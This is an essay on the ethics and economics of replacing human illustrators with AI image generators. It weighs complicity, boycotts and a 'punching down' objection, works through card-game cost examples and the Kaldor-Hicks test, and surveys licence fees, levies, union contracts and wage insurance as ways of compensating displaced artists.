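The philosopher de Fine Licht (2025) argues in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education* that the complicity argument rules out too much, since universities could hardly operate if they had to avoid taking part in every harmful system. The same is true of a blogger, whose computer may contain metal from badly run mines. Critics can reply that complicity comes in degrees, and so does the difficulty of avoiding it. A blogger can publish a post without an AI image far more easily than they can live without a computer.

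### Boycotts and human-made magazines

Joseph Chu proposed in the Forum debate that people boycott AI that could replace human workers, much as vegans avoid animal products. Chu would exempt AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because it does something people cannot. People can begin a boycott at once, without an agreement between governments, and many artists already support one. Chu thinks that if enough customers joined, "organic art" could survive as a more expensive alternative to AI art, as organic food has.

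David Joyner, an associate dean of computing, makes the same comparison in Georgia Tech's *'AI Veganism'*. People who are slow to adopt a new technology usually accept it once they get used to it. Joyner expects some opponents of AI to keep refusing it, as vegans refuse animal products, because their reasons are ethical and familiarity doesn't remove them. At most about 4% of Americans are vegan, but that has been enough to support specialist food companies.

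A small boycott would help some artists without saving the trade. Suppose artists in one country would otherwise lose 40,000 commissions a year to AI. If the customers behind 4% of those commissions refused to switch, artists would keep 1,600 of them.

The comparison with veganism also has a flaw. Someone who eats beans instead of chicken reduces the demand for chickens, which is the whole aim. Someone who stops using image generators reduces the demand for AI but doesn't create demand for illustrators unless they also pay for a drawing. A boycott therefore suits people who mainly object to AI companies, while people worried about artists' incomes would do better to commission an artist.

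Sandberg considered organic art in 2022, when asking whether magazines have a moral duty to buy their pictures from people. Most magazines make too little profit to pay extra for human work unless readers value it. A magazine could advertise that people wrote and drew everything in it. Without that demand from readers, artists would probably need unions or governments to make human illustration compulsory, and would then depend on them. Somebody would also have to decide who counts as an artist and which kinds of art deserve support.

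Sandberg also doubts that buying illustrations is always the best way to support illustrators. Some consider political cartoons a chore and would rather have the money and work on something of their own. Others enjoy the commissions or learn from them, so money alone would not make up for losing them. Sandberg doesn't settle whether magazines have this duty. A magazine that has always commissioned its covers has a stronger reason to continue than a new one has to start, because its illustrators will certainly lose income if it stops.

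### From a game portrait to a studio

The table applies these tests to five uses of AI. The chances and fees are invented for illustration, and the expected loss ignores any other work the artists find.

| Use of AI | Chance that an artist would otherwise have been paid | Pay at stake | Expected loss | "Punching down" objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private game portrait | 2% | $100 | $2 | Lapses |
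| Blog header | 5% | $300 | $15 | Weak, unless the blogger used to pay |
| Independent game made without a budget | 10% | $3,000 | $300 | Weak if the developer is poor |
| Publisher's book cover | 95% | $1,000 | $950 | Strongest |
| Studio replacing ten artists | Nearly 100% | $600,000 a year | About $600,000 a year | Strong for low-paid staff |

Someone who plays a fantasy role-playing game might use AI to generate a picture of a character to show to four friends. Sandberg has used AI to make pictures for a role-playing game. Almost certainly nobody loses a fee unless the player used to commission such portraits, and too few people see the picture for it to set an example. The "punching down" objection doesn't apply here, however rich the player is, because it requires that someone worse off has lost something. The player may still be complicit in how the developer trained the model, but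 that is a separate complaint.

The objection is weak against most bloggers who use AI header images, because most personal blogs never paid for pictures. It is much stronger against a well-paid programmer who used to commission a header every month and stopped in 2023. Twelve commissions a year at $300 come to $3,600, more than a tenth of the income of an illustrator who earns $30,000. The objection is also stronger against a company's blog, since the company probably has a marketing budget.

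**An independent game.** A developer who works alone and earns $15,000 a year uses AI to make thirty pictures for a game. Without AI, the developer would probably have drawn them badly or abandoned the game. But an artist might have drawn them for a share of the sales, so there is some chance that using AI displaced someone. The finished game also competes with games whose makers paid for their art. Even so, the developer is no better off than most illustrators, so critics have little to object to on the income reading. If the game sells well and the developer makes $200,000, low income no longer justifies using AI to illustrate the sequel.

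A publisher that has commissioned every book cover for thirty years can't claim that it would otherwise have gone without cover art. If it issues forty books a year and generates all the covers, illustrators lose about $40,000 a year. Many of them are freelancers on low incomes, and a profitable publisher could easily afford their fees. The covers appear in bookshops, so other publishers may copy the practice. All the objection's factual premises are likely to be true here, and the publisher can foresee the loss without estimating probabilities. The objection is weaker against a small press close to bankruptcy, and weaker still against a novelist who earns $15,000 and self-publishes.

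**A studio that replaces its staff.** A studio that dismisses ten artists on $60,000 each causes by far the largest loss of the five cases, and knows who will bear it. But salaried animators often earn more than the average worker, and a few may earn more than the manager who dismisses them. The income reading therefore fits a publisher's freelancers better than many studio artists. The power reading fits the studio best, because the artists depend on the studio for their whole income. Most of the blame falls on the managers who decide on the dismissals, and much less on an employee they order to use the generator. Someone who buys the studio's next game is in roughly Carla's position, as one customer among a million.

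## Who should benefit from the money saved

A publisher that generates its pictures with AI saves the money it would have paid illustrators. It may keep this money, pass it on to customers or give some of it to the illustrators who lost the work. Whether illustrators have been treated unfairly depends partly on which of these happens.

### A hundred cards

When image generators were new, a card game publisher typically paid $200 to $1,000 for the illustration on one card, and a set could need 100 or more illustrations. At $200 each, 100 illustrations cost $20,000. Each picture took about half an hour to make with an early generator, because several attempts usually failed. At $30 an hour, the labor for 100 pictures cost $1,500. A month's subscription with private images cost $50, so the total was $1,550 and the publisher saved $18,450.

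These early prices leave out some work on both sides. A publisher that wants a distinctive look might spend 25 hours finding it before generating any cards, which adds $750. Hiring illustrators also takes time, since somebody has to write briefs, review sketches and ask for changes. At half an hour per card, that adds $1,500 to the cost of the illustrators' pictures.

The publisher gets the saving first. It pays for the art once, however many copies it sells, so a publisher without close rivals has little reason to cut the price of its game when art gets cheaper. If rivals use image generators too, some will cut prices to win customers and the others will have to follow. A publisher that sells 2,000 copies and passes on the whole saving charges each customer about $9 less.

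The AI company gets $50 for the subscription. The publisher would still save money if it cost $10,000, but competition from other generators keeps the price down. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum debate thought the main effect of generating a picture was to use up AI companies' computing power. If so, the companies' investors pay for part of the publisher's saving.

The illustrators lose $20,000 in fees but gain time for other work. If each picture takes ten hours, they have 1,000 hours to fill. If they earn $8,000 in that time, they are $12,000 worse off.

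### The compensation test

Economists often judge such changes by the Kaldor-Hicks compensation test, named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off. The card set passes, because the publisher could pay the illustrators $12,000 out of its $18,450 and keep $6,450.

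Replacing the illustrators makes society richer only if they spend the 1,000 freed hours on something useful or enjoyable. If they found no other work and put no value on the free time, they would lose the full $20,000, which is more than the publisher gains. But the hours need to be worth only $1,550 in total, the cost of generating the pictures, or $1.55 an hour. Replacing the illustrators would therefore make society richer in nearly every realistic case.

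A change can pass the test even if the winners keep everything. Illustrators who have lost $12,000 still have that much less for rent if the publisher could compensate them but doesn't. When a change passes, the publisher could afford to leave everyone better off, so its failure to do so is harder to excuse. The test also treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever has it, so a change can pass even if it hurts poor people more than it helps rich ones.

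Defenders of the test answer that finding and repaying everyone who loses money would be very expensive, and that illustrators also gain when machines make other things cheaper. But at a saving of $9 per card game, an illustrator who loses $10,000 a year would have to buy more than 1,000 games a year to break even.

### The case for letting the change run

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, thinks the winners' gains are too large to give up. In *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, written during the artists' protests of December 2022, he argues that the value of "nearly free, personalized entertainment would be truly massive". He sympathises with artists who will lose income, but doesn't think protecting them is worth a technologically poorer world. He spends most of the essay warning people who fear advanced AI against backing the artists' campaign just to slow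 the technology down.

Small benefits to many people can add up. If a million listeners each get $20 worth of enjoyment a year from songs made to their taste, the total is $20 million. That would repay 1,000 musicians who each lose $15,000, with $5 million left over. However, a government cannot tax the enjoyment of a free song, so it would have to raise the $15 million elsewhere.

A commenter on the essay doubted that cheap entertainment is worth so much and wanted the question decided democratically, arguing that developing AI involves choosing which ways of life remain open to people, including the life of an artist. Matthew Barnett might well win such a vote, because people who enjoy cheap entertainment far outnumber those who make it for a living. The commenter's stronger point was that most visual artists wanted consent or payment, not a complete ban on training with copyrighted work.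 If they can have that without stopping the technology, helping artists doesn't require giving up a richer world.

A 2025 Econlib article predicts that the market will split in two. AI will make the trivial pictures that nobody would have paid for, while people will still do most of the valuable commissions because they better understand what a client wants. The artists who lose work will be those near the dividing line, whose work buyers value only a little more than the AI version. These artists may be just as talented as the others.

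Suppose a human illustration costs $200 and a generated one costs $15.50. A client who values the human illustration at $230 and the generated one at $100 would come out $30 ahead with the first and $84.50 ahead with the second, and so switches to AI. A client who values the human illustration at $900 stays with the illustrator, at least until generated pictures improve. Once that client values a generated picture at $850, the illustrator loses this job too.

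One reader of the article raised the possibility that AI might take the top of the market as well. The economist who wrote the article replied that AI is very hard to talk to, but that is a weakness of the software in 2025, and developers are working to fix it. Another reader rewrote the article's opening with horses in place of artists, and the economist pointed out that people still ride for recreation. Those riders pay to ride, though, while illustrators need somebody to pay them for their work.

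### What else the money could do

Lower prices help customers, who may be richer or poorer than the illustrators. A $9 discount on a hobby game mostly benefits people who can afford hobbies. Cheaper school textbooks would be a better use of the same saving.

The publisher could instead make a more ambitious game. With $18,450 it could pay a designer for 615 hours at $30 an hour, or commission 18 paintings at $1,000 each for the most important cards. If it pays the designer, the money moves from illustrators to someone who may earn more than they do. A beginner with a budget of $5,000 could never have bought 100 illustrations, but can generate them and spend the remaining $3,450 on an editor, playtesters and printing. This gives those people work without taking a fee from any illustrator.

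An established publisher could also pay the people it stops hiring. If ten illustrators each drew ten cards per set, each loses $2,000 per set. The publisher could give each of them a single payment of half that amount, $10,000 in total, and still be $8,450 ahead. It knows their names and what they used to earn, which no government office does. The payment wouldn't replace a career, but it would give them some time to find other clients. A new publisher has no former illustrators to pay, and it is much harder to say whom it has displaced.

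### Giving the saving to much poorer people

The publisher's owner could use $18,450 to give $500 each to 36 people who live on $1,000 a year. On the logarithmic measure, $17 benefits one of them as much as a $500 fee benefits an illustrator who earns $30,000 a year.

If the owner gives the money away, the "punching down" objection is much weaker, because the people who gain are far worse off than the people who lose. A charity that generates pictures for its own leaflets may achieve this without a separate donation if it spends the savings on the people it serves.

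The argument does not justify the saving if the donation is never made. Excusing the saving anyway would repeat the mistake of excusing a winner who could have repaid the losers but didn't. A donation that would have happened anyway doesn't count either. Someone who gives $2,000 every year and still gives $2,000 after saving $500 on an illustration has kept the whole $500. If the owner always gives away a tenth of the profits, the saving adds $1,845 to the gift, and that is the amount to weigh against the illustrators' loss.

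The owner could also use the $17 figure to cancel a $500 commission, send $17 abroad, keep $483 and claim to have done as much good as harm. The illustrator would get nothing, which matters most if they had a claim to the work. A publisher that has promised someone a year of commissions can't break the promise and send the money to charity instead, but a new publisher that has made no promises is free to choose the better cause.

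Another problem is that if this argument makes it wrong to hire an illustrator, it also makes nearly all spending on pleasure wrong. Giving away $500 does more good than buying an illustration, but also more good than buying concert tickets, a framed print or a pile of card games. Some philosophers, most famously Peter Singer, think that well-off people should give away far more than they do. Anyone who accepts this should cut back on holidays and restaurants as well as art, and has no special reason to cut spending on illustrators first.

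Most people keep some of their income for themselves. Once a programmer has decided how much to give away, the needs of the very poor no longer bear on whether to spend the rest on an illustrator or a better phone.

### Licence fees

Artists can share in the gains if AI companies pay to train on their work. Some picture libraries already pay contributors this way, including Shutterstock through its Contributor Fund. Such payments don't replace the right to refuse, which an artist may want whatever the fee.

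The card set shows how small the payments may be. If the AI company gave artists 30% of its $50, everyone whose work it had used would share $15, while the illustrators who lost the job would have lost $20,000 in fees. Nearly all of the saving goes to the publisher and its customers, and a licence fee paid by the AI company doesn't redistribute it. Artists could receive more only if the AI company raised its prices or new users bought many more pictures.

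The money may also go to the wrong people. The European policy group Open Future argues in *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* that payments tied to copying will do little for anyone except the largest rightsholders.

### How payment can reduce artists' sales

Paying artists for training data can also change how a picture library treats them. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) mathematically model a library that sells pictures by two artists, one better than the other, and pictures from a generator trained on their work.

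The model places customers along a line according to their taste, with one artist at each end. A customer values a picture less the further their taste is from the artist's. Once the generator has been trained on both artists' work, it can match every customer's taste exactly. In the main version of the model, the generator's pictures are as good as the average of the two artists' pictures, or better if the generator was already capable before this training.

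The library sets one price for both artists' pictures and another for AI pictures. Each artist has running costs and leaves if their income falls below those costs, taking their work out of the training data. The library keeps 70% of the income from human pictures and pays the artists 30%. Luo and colleagues compare two rules for the income from AI pictures.

The library pays artists nothing for training and keeps all the AI income, and artists must allow training if they want to sell through it. The library still needs the weaker artist's work for training, so it must keep human-made pictures cheap to leave that artist enough sales to cover their costs.

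Artists may refuse to let AI train on their work, but those who agree split 30% of the AI income equally. The weaker artist can now cover their costs without selling any pictures. The library no longer has to protect that artist's sales, so it raises the price of human-made pictures and more customers choose AI.

The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its numerical examples, scaled to 1,000 customers. The better artist's picture is worth $70 to a customer whose taste it matches perfectly, the weaker artist's $40 and an AI picture $55. The artists' incomes are before costs of about $900 for the better artist and $516 for the weaker one.

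| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a human picture | $27.50 | $35.10 | $62.50 |
| Price of an AI picture | None on sale | $55 | $55 |
| Weaker artist's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Better artist's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| Customers who choose AI | 0 | 602 | 925 |
| Customers who buy nothing | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Weaker artist's income | $1,031 | $516 | $7,631 |
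| Better artist's income | $3,506 | $3,675 | $9,038 |

The generator is equally good and costs the same under both rules, so payment alone makes the weaker artist lose the last 49 customers, but that artist's income rises almost fifteenfold. If the software improves enough, the better artist also stops selling pictures, and both live entirely on training income.

The artists together gain about $12,500 from the payment rule. The library loses about $4,000, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it. Customers lose about $5,900, because human pictures cost more and the library charges for AI pictures exactly what they are worth to the buyer. The artists could repay both and have about $2,600 left, so the payment rule passes the compensation test, but nobody actually repays the losers, who this time include customers.

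Several assumptions favour this result. The generator earns nothing without the two artists' work, and an artist who leaves can withdraw it. Luo and colleagues accept that a library with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect anyone's sales, even without payment. Customers are also assumed to get the AI picture they want without effort, and if prompting is difficult enough, the weaker artist starts selling again. Dividing the money by quality would move about $2,100 from the weaker artist to the better one in this example, but would not restore any sales.

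The model fits a picture library that sells both human-made and AI-generated pictures better than Midjourney, which doesn't sell illustrators' work and so has no such sales to protect. It also has only two artists sharing the AI income. In a real library with thousands of contributors, one artist's departure would hardly affect the generator, and each artist's share could be too small to live on. Still, the model shows that a policy can raise artists' incomes while leaving them with less work. Illustrators who mainly worry about rent would welcome that, but those who want people to choose their drawings might not.

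### Levies

A levy is a compulsory charge on AI companies that goes into a common fund. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar, proposed one in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration* to make up for the income authors will lose as software replaces them. Josef Drexl, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, favours a similar charge. According to the Max Planck Society's *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*, collecting societies, which gather royalties for their members, would pay the money to authors whether or not a developer had used their work.

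Drexl argues that an AI-written article can take a journalist's readers without copying anything, which copyright does not forbid. A levy for displacement therefore shouldn't depend on proof of copying. In *EU Copyright Reform*, Drexl (2026) adds that democracy could suffer if AI drove creative professionals out of the market.

This addresses the "punching down" objection more directly than a licence fee does, because it compensates people for lost work. But Drexl would pay each author a supplement in proportion to what they had received from a collecting society over the past five years. If the supplement were 20%, an author who had received €10,000 would get €2,000 and one who had received €200 would get €40. An illustrator who lives on one-off fees might get almost nothing, and a beginner would get nothing.

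The size of the levy matters as much as its design. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, has called for a levy on AI companies' revenue in Europe to support new creative work. AFP reports that Mistral suggests a rate of 1.0% to 1.5%. On the card publisher's $50 subscription, that is at most 75 cents. If AI companies took in €10 billion a year in Europe, the fund would get €100 million to €150 million. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a figure of about 8 million workers in Europe's creative and cultural sector, so an equal share would be less than €19 a year. The money could do more good if it went only to people with low incomes or large losses.

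In the same resolution, adopted in March 2026, the European Parliament asked for fair payment for past uses of copyrighted work, but opposed letting AI companies buy a global training licence for a flat fee. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) promises to look for ways to make licensing easier and help rightsholders get paid, but does not promise a levy.

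### Union contracts

Unions can bargain with the studios that save money by using AI, whereas licence fees and levies apply to AI companies. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, has a film and television contract that runs from May 2026 to May 2030. According to WGA (2026), the union's own summary, a studio must tell the Guild if it licenses writers' scripts to train a commercial AI generator. The Guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The contract sets no minimum payment, so writers may still receive no money.

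American actors won firmer terms in a four-year film and television contract, which members of their union, SAG-AFTRA, approved with 91.4% of the votes cast (Screen Daily, 2026). The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) states that a studio using a digital copy of an actor that was made outside the production must pay at least the normal day rate. The actor also gets residuals, the payments for later showings, if an ordinary performance would have earned them. These rules remove much of what a studio would save by using the copy instead of the actor.

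The contract also covers synthetic performers, which look like real people but aren't copies of anyone in particular. Studios agree not to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film. If a studio breaks this promise, the union can seek damages greater than the wage an actor would have earned.

That last rule matters because it can make cheating cost more than hiring an actor. Suppose an actor would cost $1,300, a synthetic performer costs $100, and the union catches half of all violations. If damages could not exceed the lost wage, a studio that cheated would pay $750 on average and save money. With damages of $5,000, it would pay $2,600 on average. For training licences, though, actors, like writers, have only a right to notice and a discussion.

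Video game performers went on strike for almost a year before they won a contract in 2025. The contract requires their consent for digital copies of them and lets them suspend that consent during a strike. It does not cover the artists who draw the games. Freelance illustrators would find it hard to win anything similar, partly because American competition law generally forbids self-employed people from setting prices together.

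### Taxes and income support

General taxation applies to the part of the saving that a levy on AI companies misses. If the card publisher keeps the $18,450 as profit and pays tax at 25%, the government gets about $4,600, thousands of times as much as Mistral's levy would raise from the same set of cards. If the publisher cuts its prices instead, it has no extra profit to tax, but its customers have more to spend on other things, and the government can tax some of that spending.

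The government could use the money to help anyone whose income has fallen, including typists and programming graduates, without deciding whose work is art or whether AI caused the loss. But ordinary income support may miss many illustrators. Someone whose earnings drop from $30,000 to $20,000 has lost a third of their income but may still earn too much to qualify.

Wage insurance would suit them better. It pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new earnings for a limited time. If it covered half the difference for two years, this illustrator would receive $5,000 a year. A programmer whose earnings fell from $130,000 to $40,000 would receive $45,000 a year, so a government that cares most about lower-paid workers would need to cap the payments. Freelancers' earnings also vary from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so the scheme would have to compare averages over several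 years to avoid compensating people for a single bad year.
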